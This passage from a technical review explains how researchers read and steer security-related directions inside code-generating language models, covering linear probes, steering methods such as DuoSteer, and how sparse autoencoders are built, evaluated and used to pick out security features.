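Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether the model separates types of weakness. They sorted only insecure programs into four groups: use of `eval` (a function that runs text as code), unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code), memory errors and missing input validation. The activations formed visible clusters. A linear classifier scored highest at layer 14, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.72, and scored no more than 0.48 in layers 20 to 25. These results seem to contradict the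 paper's claim that the clusters appear in layers 20 to 25, after the general security direction.

A model can form such clusters without having learned anything about security, because code that calls `eval` looks different from code that manages memory, whether or not either is safe.

### Comparing two versions is easier than judging one

A direction that separates the two answers to a multiple-choice question may be of little use for a single program. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, compared the two situations in eight models, using pairs of C code samples from before and after security fixes. They computed a mean-difference direction from some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. On average across layers 3 to 23, the vulnerable version lay further along the direction than the fixed version in about 85% of the test pairs. In layer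 27, the last measured, the share fell to about 70%.

Linear probes that scored each piece of code on its own did much worse, with a best AUROC of about 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the effect of code length hardly changed the result.

Both results can hold because a program's purpose and its author's style affect the score much more than the flaw does. Suppose one program scores 5.0 along the direction when fixed and 5.3 when vulnerable, while another scores 2.0 when fixed and 2.3 when vulnerable. The direction orders both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates vulnerable from secure code, because the first program's fixed version scores higher than the second program's vulnerable version.

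Recognising the type of weakness was easier. Probes distinguishing two types, using only vulnerable code, had a median AUROC of 0.88. This supports the view that clusters by weakness type mostly represent what the code does.

Melo and colleagues also point out that the secure version in each pair is always the later one, so the direction may partly represent what patches tend to do to code. On average, a direction learned from one family of weaknesses correctly ordered 84% of pairs from other families. That would happen if the model had a general concept of either vulnerability or patched code. Pairs from before and after ordinary clean-up work could distinguish these two explanations, but there are few such collections for C.

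### Does the model notice the flaw while writing it?

Wendlinger and colleagues say that models are often aware of a vulnerability as they write it. Their evidence is the cosine between the security direction and the activation vector at each token. In their example, the three highest values are in a function that hashes passwords securely, and the three lowest are in a version that uses the outdated MD5. They do not report how often this pattern occurs.

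Timing is also a problem, because the activation vector at a token helps determine the next token. A low value at `md5` would therefore show only that the model represents the flaw once it has written that word. Showing that the model represented it beforehand would require measuring the activation at the token before `md5` in many programs. The claim is plausible, since models can often identify flaws in code they have just written, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

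### Where security can be read and what drives the output

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using code the model had written itself. Their dataset, CodeSec-Pairs, has 9,342 pairs of Python programs and covers five weaknesses. In 4,260 of the pairs, both programs answer the same ordinary prompt, and CodeQL flagged one but not the other. In the rest, the insecure program comes from a prompt that asked for the weakness. The researchers used these pairs only to test which attention heads matter.

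They trained a separate linear probe for each weakness and layer, on activations averaged over the whole program. These probes reached an accuracy of 71% to 87%. They detected four of the weaknesses most accurately in layers 9 to 11, and missing certificate checks most accurately in the last layer. The task was easier than the one Melo and colleagues set, because each probe dealt with one weakness in code from one model. The probes were also trained to predict CodeQL's results, which can differ from whether the code is actually secure.

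Since a good probe does not show that the model uses the information, Yan and Yao also tested individual heads by setting their output to zero and calculating how this changed the model's preference for secure code:

δ = log-likelihood of the secure program − log-likelihood of the insecure program

Each log-likelihood is averaged per token so longer programs are not at a disadvantage. The causal effect of a head is δ with the head's output set to zero minus δ in the intact model, averaged over many pairs. A negative effect means the head normally favours the secure version.

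The causal tests covered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024 in the model. For all five weaknesses, a head's probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the size of its causal effect (rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.02). The most influential head for each weakness ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy.

A gap like this can have several causes. A head may add information about security to the residual stream that no later layer uses to predict the next token. Another head may carry no clear signal about security but still affect whether the model writes `json` or the less safe `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in the data it loads. The probes also use activations averaged over whole programs, while a vulnerability may depend on a single token.

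The correlation leaves out the 768 heads with the least accurate probes, which narrows the range of probe accuracy and can hide a relationship that exists across all heads. Disabling one head at a time also misses heads that can compensate for each other.

Yan and Yao also steered the model by adding the same kind of mean-difference direction either to the heads with the best probes or to those with the strongest causal effects. The two methods differed most for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. Steering the causal heads cut the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering the heads with the best probes only cut it to 52.9%. However, they report the best setting for each method, and for cross-site scripting the steering was half as strong for the heads with the best probes as for the causal heads. For the other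 four weaknesses, the two methods differed by between 2 and 12 percentage points.

When correctness is also counted, the heads with the most accurate probes do better than the most influential heads on three of the five weaknesses. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to what drives the output, but this does not mean the most influential heads are always the best place to intervene.

### The trade-off between security and correctness

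A model can produce fewer vulnerabilities by producing less working code. When Wendlinger and colleagues added a comment about security to StarCoder2's prompts, 81.7% of its distinct, compilable programs counted as secure, but only 19.6% of its answers worked, compared with 73.0% without the comment. With the comment added, the model often wrote only comments and no code.

Their own method, SCS-Code, adds the security direction at a single layer, to every token of the prompt and the answer. They used the direction from Python for all languages, with α = 1. CodeGuard+, the main benchmark, has 91 tasks covering 34 CWEs, and combines unit tests with two static analysers. The table gives the results before and after steering:

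| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% |
| Mistral | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% |
| Code Llama | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% |

The joint rate rose in every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 points, and only Code Llama lost a noticeable amount of working code. In one example, Llama 3.1 built a database command by joining strings when steered towards insecurity, and used placeholders when steered towards security. On CWEval, where the tests run the programs and check for the weakness directly, the joint rate rose by one to three points in the four models tested.

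It is less clear that the direction acts on security specifically. Wendlinger and colleagues compared it with random directions of the same length, which left Llama 3.1's joint rate at 49.0%. But in this model, steering only raised the share of working programs that were secure from 61.5% to 61.9%. Most of the improvement came from more programs working. In the other five models, this share rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points, but Wendlinger and colleagues report no random control for those models. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the joint rate in four models and slightly raised it in two. With stronger steering (α = 3), Llama 3.1's joint rate was slightly lower than without steering.

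Yan and Yao found a sharper trade-off when they used a security direction alone. For code injection, steering the most influential heads cut the share of vulnerable programs from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 25.5% to 9.8%. Their solution, DuoSteer, adds a direction for correctness. This direction is the average for secure programs that work minus the average for secure programs that don't. Both groups are secure, so the difference should contain little information about security.

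Each direction has its own set of influential heads. If z is the output of a head, DuoSteer changes it to

z ← z + αₛvₛ/σ + α꜀v꜀/σ

where vₛ is the security direction, v꜀ is the correctness direction and σ is the typical variation in the head's output. Each term applies only if the head belongs to the corresponding set. The researchers used CodeQL to detect vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 to judge correctness, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

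| Weakness | Vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Missing certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

With DuoSteer, the share of vulnerable programs fell by 26 points on average and correctness rose by 7.5 points, so it avoided the trade-off overall, but not for every weakness. Correctness fell for path traversal and cross-site scripting, and the share of vulnerable programs rose slightly for missing certificate checks.

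These figures are somewhat optimistic because Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths on the same 51 to 70 questions per weakness that they used to measure the results. To rank settings, they multiplied the share of correct programs by the share of programs without a detected vulnerability. This product equals the share of programs with both properties only if the two are independent. When they chose the settings on separate data, the product still rose clearly for three weaknesses, barely changed for code injection and fell for path traversal.

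The best result also depends on how the model picks tokens. For unsafe deserialization, the product reached 94.1% when the model always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, which is common in practice, it rose from about 10% to 39.6%. In a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the product rose by 5 to 20 points for each of the five weaknesses.

A more basic concern is that CodeQL both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so steering might partly push the model towards insecure code that CodeQL doesn't recognise. An independent security test that attacks the programs would help show whether this happens. Correctness was checked independently on the three weaknesses with unit tests, where the test results moved in the same direction as GPT-4.1's verdicts.

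At the heads that matter for security, the average cosine between the security and correctness directions was between −0.20 and 0.15, depending on the weakness, so the two concepts do not seem to be opposites inside the model. This is consistent with the low cosine that Wendlinger and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. A single direction that contrasts programs with both properties against programs with neither did worse than DuoSteer on all five weaknesses. If the two concepts are largely separate, ordinary steering may reduce correctness partly because the security direction also contains other things.

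### What labelled directions leave out

The linear representation hypothesis implies that a mean-difference direction can easily contain several concepts. If each activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, averaging and subtracting gives

v = Σ (mean of fᵢ over secure examples − mean of fᵢ over insecure examples) dᵢ

Every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets is therefore part of v. Suppose the secure programs in a dataset score higher on average by 0.8 on "uses a placeholder", by 0.5 on "input is harmless" and by 0.3 on "has an error message". Then v is 0.8d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.3d₃, and steering with v adds all three directions in these proportions. One cannot work out the parts from v alone, because many sets of directions add up to the same vector.

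Adding more pairs of the same kind does not help. Wendlinger and colleagues found that a direction computed from about 50 pairs has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.99 with the one from their full dataset. The average settles quickly, but it could settle on a mixture.

The pairs in CodeSec-Pairs suggest that such mixing matters. Steering worked best for unsafe deserialization, where about 71% of the pairs replace a dangerous function with a safe one. It worked worst for path traversal, where most pairs have no single dominant kind of edit. Five weaknesses are too few to establish a pattern. Also, a direction learned mostly from one kind of replacement may represent "avoid `pickle`" more than "do not deserialize untrusted data".

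A mean-difference direction can also miss other ways the model reaches secure code. Yan and Yao added a list of pitfalls to the prompt and looked at cases where this turned a vulnerable answer into a secure one. At the most influential head, the change in activations was almost orthogonal to the security direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.02. The prompt and the steering both made the code safer, but apparently through different mechanisms.

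All these methods need labelled examples, so each new concept takes extra work. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a system that has a separate probe and correction for each type of vulnerability and steers only when the probe detects a risk. Covering another type requires more pairs, unless an existing direction transfers to it. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), on the misuse of cryptographic functions, describes transfer between vulnerabilities as an open question.

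Labels are hardest to get for some of the weaknesses that matter most. CodeQL can recognise many uses of a dangerous function, but it cannot check code against an application's unwritten rules about who may see which data. Wu and colleagues found that coding agents almost never produced secure code in these cases. A labelled dataset also cannot reveal a distinction that nobody thought to look for, such as one the model might make between input from a stranger and input from a logged-in user.

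## How a sparse autoencoder builds a wider feature space

Dictionary learning is meant to separate the features that a mean-difference direction mixes together, and it needs no labels. It searches for one large set of directions so that each of a model's activation vectors can be rebuilt from just a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fast, approximate way to do this.

### Dictionary learning

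Dictionary learning takes the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis and adds a fixed offset b:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and each strength fᵢ is zero or positive. There are more directions than coordinates, but only a few strengths are above zero at any one token. The full set of directions is called the *dictionary*.

Sparsity makes the problem solvable, as in compressed sensing. With 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 directions, usually only one list of strengths with about 50 active entries fits a given vector. Finding that list exactly is very hard in general because there are so many possible combinations, so practical methods approximate it.

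*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) traces the idea to work on images in the 1990s, when Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from the data itself. In 2023 two groups showed that SAEs could find interpretable directions in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer transformer, while parallel work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) studied somewhat larger models.

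Bricken and colleagues also tried classic dictionary-learning methods but preferred SAEs for two reasons. An SAE can process billions of activation vectors, and it is only about as powerful as one feed-forward layer. A stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. One latent was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. At high activations, the share rose to 98%. The neuron that correlated best with this latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using that direction. They picked this latent because it was easy to check. The example shows that an SAE can isolate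 a concept that no neuron isolates, but not how often this happens.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit is a *latent*, a candidate for a feature. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec f + b

Row i of W_enc is the direction the SAE uses to compute latent i, and c contains one offset per latent. Column i of W_dec is dᵢ, the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction â. With 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 latents, each matrix has about 268 million entries.

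A latent's encoder (reading) direction can differ from its decoder (writing) direction. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another small model, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between the two. Bricken and colleagues observed that when several latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions are further apart, which reduces interference between the latents.

Training minimises the average of

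L = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which increases the loss when latents are active, and λ sets its strength. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

### Training

Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and saved the vectors of neuron activations for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these 10 billion vectors so that each batch of 8,192 came from many different texts. In each of a million steps, they encoded and decoded one batch and adjusted the autoencoder's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Most later dictionaries for large models use activations from the residual stream instead of the neurons.

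If decoder directions could be any length, training could cut the penalty by 90% without changing the reconstruction, by dividing every strength by 10 and making every direction 10 times as long. Bricken and colleagues therefore kept every decoder direction at length one.

Another problem is *dead latents*, which stop activating during training and then receive no gradient that could revive them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had been inactive for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors, and pointed each one at an input the SAE was reconstructing badly.

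Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first read and wrote along the same direction. They also added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE they trained on GPT-4.

Under one definition, a latent is dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. A latent for a vulnerability that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually meet that definition even if it worked perfectly.

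### What a fast encoder gets wrong

In the earlier example, the model stores SQL injection, weak hashing and buffer overflow in two coordinates, as directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has learned the right dictionary, with one latent for each concept. When SQL injection and weak hashing are both fully active, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the SAE should return strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for the three concepts, respectively.

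Exact sparse coding does this. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged. Every non-negative list that rebuilds (0.5, 0.87) therefore has the form

(1 + t, 1 + t, t), with t ≥ 0

The sum of the strengths is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0. The sparsest solution is (1, 1, 0), the correct answer.

An SAE has to compute its feature values in one step. If its encoder works like the toy model's readout, it returns the same values, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this case but would give a lone concept a value of 2. If single concepts and pairs are equally common, the best scaling factor is 1.2, which gives a lone concept a value of 1.2 and each member of a pair a value of 0.6.

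No other choice of weights and offsets solves the problem completely. The latent for SQL injection should be 1 when the concept appears alone, with weak hashing, or with buffer overflow. These three cases are points in the plane that do not lie on one line. The encoder computes a linear function plus an offset, which can equal 1 at all three points only if it equals 1 everywhere. The latent would then also be active when SQL injection is absent.

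O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. When two or more features of any strength can be active together, no encoder of this type matches the best sparse solution, even if the features are fully recoverable. They call the difference the *amortisation gap*.

The L1 penalty causes a separate error, called *shrinkage*. Suppose one concept is active at strength 1 and the SAE assigns it activation f. The loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives the example of λ = 1, where the best value is one half even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. Shrinkage occurs even with a single concept and a perfect encoder, so interference does not cause it. For the pair of concepts,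 even exact sparse coding returns 1 − λ for each under the penalty.

| Method | SQL injection | Weak hashing | Buffer overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sparse coding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparse coding with an L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One-step encoder with ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-step encoder, then recalculated strengths | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row uses a repair that Gao and colleagues tested on real SAEs. They kept the latents the encoder had activated and recalculated only their strengths, which noticeably improved the reconstruction. The repair fails if the encoder doesn't activate a latent that should be active, as happens when weak hashing at strength 0.4 appears with SQL injection at strength 1.

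Missing a latent is more serious for security than getting its strength wrong, because a value of zero hides the vulnerability, while a halved value can still reveal it if the alarm threshold is low enough.

O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. Sparse coding estimated the features' strengths more than 10% better, measured by correlation with the true values. The researchers also tried a more powerful encoder, with an extra hidden layer, on GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o described each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score for these predictions was 0.83 with the more powerful encoder and about 0.6 with the ordinary SAE.

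This is some evidence that simple encoders make latents harder to interpret, but it comes from one layer of a small model, and O'Neill and colleagues do not know why the difference is so large. It also leaves open the concern that a stronger encoder might find features that the model cannot read.

### The main variants

The original design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, uses the same number both to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate how active it is. The penalty is useful for the decision but distorts the estimate. A *Gated SAE* separates the two:

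fᵢ = (1 if gᵢ > 0, otherwise 0) × ReLU(mᵢ)

Here gᵢ and mᵢ are two linear readings of the activation vector, and the penalty applies only to the gate g. To limit the extra parameters, both readings use the same direction for each latent but have their own scales and offsets. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this design on models with up to 7 billion parameters. It largely removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction, but training took up to 1.5 times as much compute.

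In the three-concept example, a gated encoder could read on-or-off concepts perfectly, because the dot product with a concept's direction is positive exactly when the concept is present. The gate would check the sign and the other reading would return 1. When strengths vary, though, the gated encoder misses the weak hashing at 0.4, as the ordinary encoder does, because a gate corrects shrinkage but does not remove interference.

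*TopK* drops the penalty. It keeps the k most active latents at each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active latents instead of searching for a suitable λ. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the advantage grew with the size of the SAE. However, it allows every token the same number of latents, although a closing bracket probably needs fewer than a variable that carries user input into a query.

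*BatchTopK* fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. After training, a fixed activation threshold replaces this total so that the latents active at one token don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold θ from the start:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

where zᵢ is the encoder's reading for latent i. A small reading caused by interference falls below the threshold, while a large one passes through at full strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that a Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same function. The thresholds are harder to train because the output jumps at θ, so training has to approximate the gradient.

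The following made-up readings for five latents show how the rules differ:

| Rule | Closing bracket: 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 | Variable `query`: 3.0, 2.5, 1.8, 0.4, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keeps 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | keeps 3.0, 2.5, 1.8, 0.4 |
| TopK, k = 2 | keeps 2.0, 0.3 | keeps 3.0, 2.5 |
| BatchTopK, four for both tokens | keeps 2.0 | keeps 3.0, 2.5, 1.8 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | keeps 2.0 | keeps 3.0, 2.5, 1.8 |

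No sparse autoencoder variant is best overall. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU are mixed when measured by how well the model still predicts text.

*Matryoshka* training can be combined with any of these rules. It requires a small first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector by itself, and requires the same of successively larger parts. This makes general concepts more likely to keep their own latents.

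### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* has the same sparse middle layer, but it learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input. Each latent detects one direction in the input and adds another to the predicted output. In principle, a transcoder could show that latents for "text from a web form" and "text in a database command" feed into one for SQL injection.

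Skip-transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents only have to account for the rest of the output. Cross-layer transcoders let a latent write to several later layers. Researchers disagree about whether transcoders improve much on the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

### Measuring quality

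The simplest measures are L0, the average number of latents active on one token, and the reconstruction error. Researchers usually compare the error with the natural variation in the activations, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

fraction of variance unexplained = mean of |a − â|² / mean of |a − ā|²

where ā is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always predicting the average scores 1. The one-step encoder above scores 0.25 on pairs of concepts, since it recovers half of each vector.

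A few very large activations can dominate this measure. If they account for 95% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only those activations already scores 0.05. They are also a problem in training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, removed extremely large activation vectors from its training data. Many of these vectors came from the first token of a text.

A low error could still hide the loss of something the model needs. Researchers therefore replace the activation vector with its reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts text:

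loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0. If replacing the vector with zeros raises the loss to 12.0 and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.2, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. This percentage overstates the quality of the reconstruction because zeros in the residual stream destroy nearly everything the model has computed. The GPT-4 SAE trained by Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

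These averages barely change when an SAE drops a rare concept. If a vulnerability matters at one token in 100,000, and dropping it raises the loss at those tokens by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.00002. The information about the vulnerability is still in the difference a − â, but a researcher who looks only at the latents will not find it.

SAEBench, a public test suite, adds more practical measures, such as whether a few latents are enough to identify a known concept and whether changing latents can remove specific knowledge from a model.

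### Good scores without meaningful latents

An SAE can improve its scores by representing concepts less clearly. In the example, we can add three latents to the dictionary along (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), the activation vectors for the three possible pairs of concepts. With TopK and k = 1, the SAE then reconstructs each concept alone and each pair perfectly with one active latent. The original dictionary needed two latents for a pair and still got the strengths wrong.

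The larger dictionary is better on both error and L0, but its latent for SQL injection turns off whenever weak hashing is also present. Someone who used that latent to detect SQL injection would miss the old login page that has both flaws. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It reconstructs every possible vector perfectly because it has a latent for each one, but it reveals no structure.

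Experiments with known features confirm that finding them depends on more than reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. In a real language model, nobody knows the correct k or whether one value suits all tokens.

Interpretability scores can also be misleading. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their transformer with randomised weights. When a language model rated the latents, those from the random transformer had a higher median score than those from the trained one. Many of the random transformer's latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. Human raters, however, preferred the trained transformer's latents. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues later found similar automated scores for trained and random models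 in several settings.

In a code model, a latent with a clear description such as "the token `md5`" is weak evidence that the model knows anything about weak hashing, because the same latent could appear in an SAE for a model that has learned nothing. The evidence would be stronger if the latent distinguished password hashing from harmless uses of MD5, such as detecting accidental file corruption, and if changing the latent affected the generated code in the expected way.

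### Public dictionaries in 2026

Training an SAE for a large model is expensive, so most researchers use dictionaries that others have released. These are the main collections:

| Collection | Models | Latents per dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and some layers of 27B | about 16,000 to 1 million | several levels |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | about 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
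| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and includes more than 400 main SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. It covers every layer of the two smaller models, with separate SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Google trained most of the SAEs on 4 to 8 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the "canonical" versions have an average L0 close to 100.

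*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all layers of the newer Gemma 3 models and adds skip-transcoders and cross-layer tools. The SAEs again use JumpReLU, now with a form of Matryoshka training. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also penalised latents that activate very often. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

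Qwen-Scope has 14 groups of TopK SAEs and covers every layer of its seven models. For the five ordinary models, each dictionary has 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has coordinates. For example, Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and its dictionaries have 64K latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their residual streams have 2,048 coordinates, and their dictionaries have 32K and 128K latents.

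Public dictionaries also exist for Llama-3.1-8B, from the model family used in several of the steering experiments above. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka training for two Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3 1B. AI companies have trained much wider SAEs on their own models. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 has 16 million latents, and the GPT-4o dictionary it used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million latents and k = 64.

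OpenAI trained that dictionary on the base model, before post-training turned it into an assistant, and then applied it to post-trained versions. Security researchers often face the same mismatch, because people write code with assistants but most Qwen-Scope dictionaries were trained on base models. The only exceptions are those for Qwen3.5-27B. A base-model dictionary may lack latents for what the model learned in post-training, which could include habits of writing secure code.

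### Training text and rare security concepts

All three collections in the table are for general-purpose models, but researchers also use them for code. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, used Gemma Scope to look for latents related to code correctness. The Qwen team trained its SAEs on text from the company's own pretraining data, which probably contains a lot of code. For security, the training text matters as much as the SAE's design, because an SAE can only learn to separate concepts that appear often enough in its training data.

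This happens because the loss is an average over tokens, so a concept's contribution depends on how often it appears. A concept that appears at one token in 1,000 adds 100 times as much error as an equally strong one that appears at one token in 100,000. If latents are scarce, training will use them for the common concept. Bricken and colleagues found that wider dictionaries contained rarer features, and that the number of features was still growing at the largest sizes they tried.

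Changing the training text has a similar effect to making a concept more common. Suppose 5% of a training set is code, and a vulnerability appears at one token in 100,000, always in code. It would appear 80,000 times in 8 billion tokens, or 1.6 million times if all the text were code. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text for most of its SAEs. That is enough for studying large activations, but such a dictionary would probably have no latents for specific vulnerabilities.

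The length of the training passages also matters. Gao and colleagues gave their models only 64 tokens of context and warn that this may be too few for the most interesting behaviour. In a real program, the line that reads a web form can be hundreds of tokens before the database query. An SAE trained only on short passages is unlikely to learn a latent for their connection. OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary used 1,024 tokens of context.

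A *specialised SAE* targets rare concepts directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work by Muhamed and colleagues that selects training text from the area of interest and replaces the average loss with a *tilted* one, which in its standard form is

L_t = (1/t) ln(mean of exp(t × loss))

When t is positive, training gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. With t = 2, an input with a loss of 1.0 has about six times as much weight as one with a loss of 0.1. This helps the SAE capture rare concepts. It could also help with vulnerabilities, but strange or noisy inputs can also have high losses, so the extra latents may not represent security concepts.

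A dictionary trained mainly on code would also have drawbacks. The experiment with the randomised transformer suggests that SAEs partly learn patterns in the text itself, so a code dictionary might separate kinds of vulnerability that the model does not distinguish. Some latents would also look more specific than they are. A latent that seems to represent unsafe code might activate on any kind of warning, including medical ones, and nobody would notice without testing it on text other than code.

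Lamsiyah and colleagues add that comparisons between general and specialised dictionaries should account for the data each was trained on, since better coverage can be mistaken for better design. A fair test for security would be to train two SAEs of the same size on the same model, one on general text and one on code, and compare how well each separates contrastive pairs for common and rare CWEs.

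## Which security features have been found, and how they are picked out

A newly trained sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands or even millions of unlabeled latents. Researchers find the few related to security mainly by comparing how active each latent is on secure and insecure code, or by having a language model describe every latent and then searching the descriptions.

### Comparing secure and insecure code

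The comparison, often called contrastive selection, applies the mean-difference method to latents. A researcher runs contrastive pairs through the model and the SAE, which gives an activation for every latent at every token. The next step is to reduce this to one number per latent for each program. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use the latent's highest activation at any token. An average could hide a vulnerability, since a latent with an activation of 3 at a single token of a 200-token function averages only 0.015. For security, the difference for latent i is then

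Δᵢ = mean of fᵢ over insecure examples − mean of fᵢ over secure examples

Ma and colleagues also divide the difference by the typical variation in the latent's activation, so a small but consistent difference can outrank a large, erratic one.

These made-up activations show what might happen with the SQL injection pair, where the insecure version joins strings and the secure one uses a placeholder:

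| What the latent responds to | Insecure | Secure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL keywords | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Question mark inside a query | 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| Plus sign that joins strings | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Second argument to `execute` | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Input that can change a database command | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe code of any kind | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

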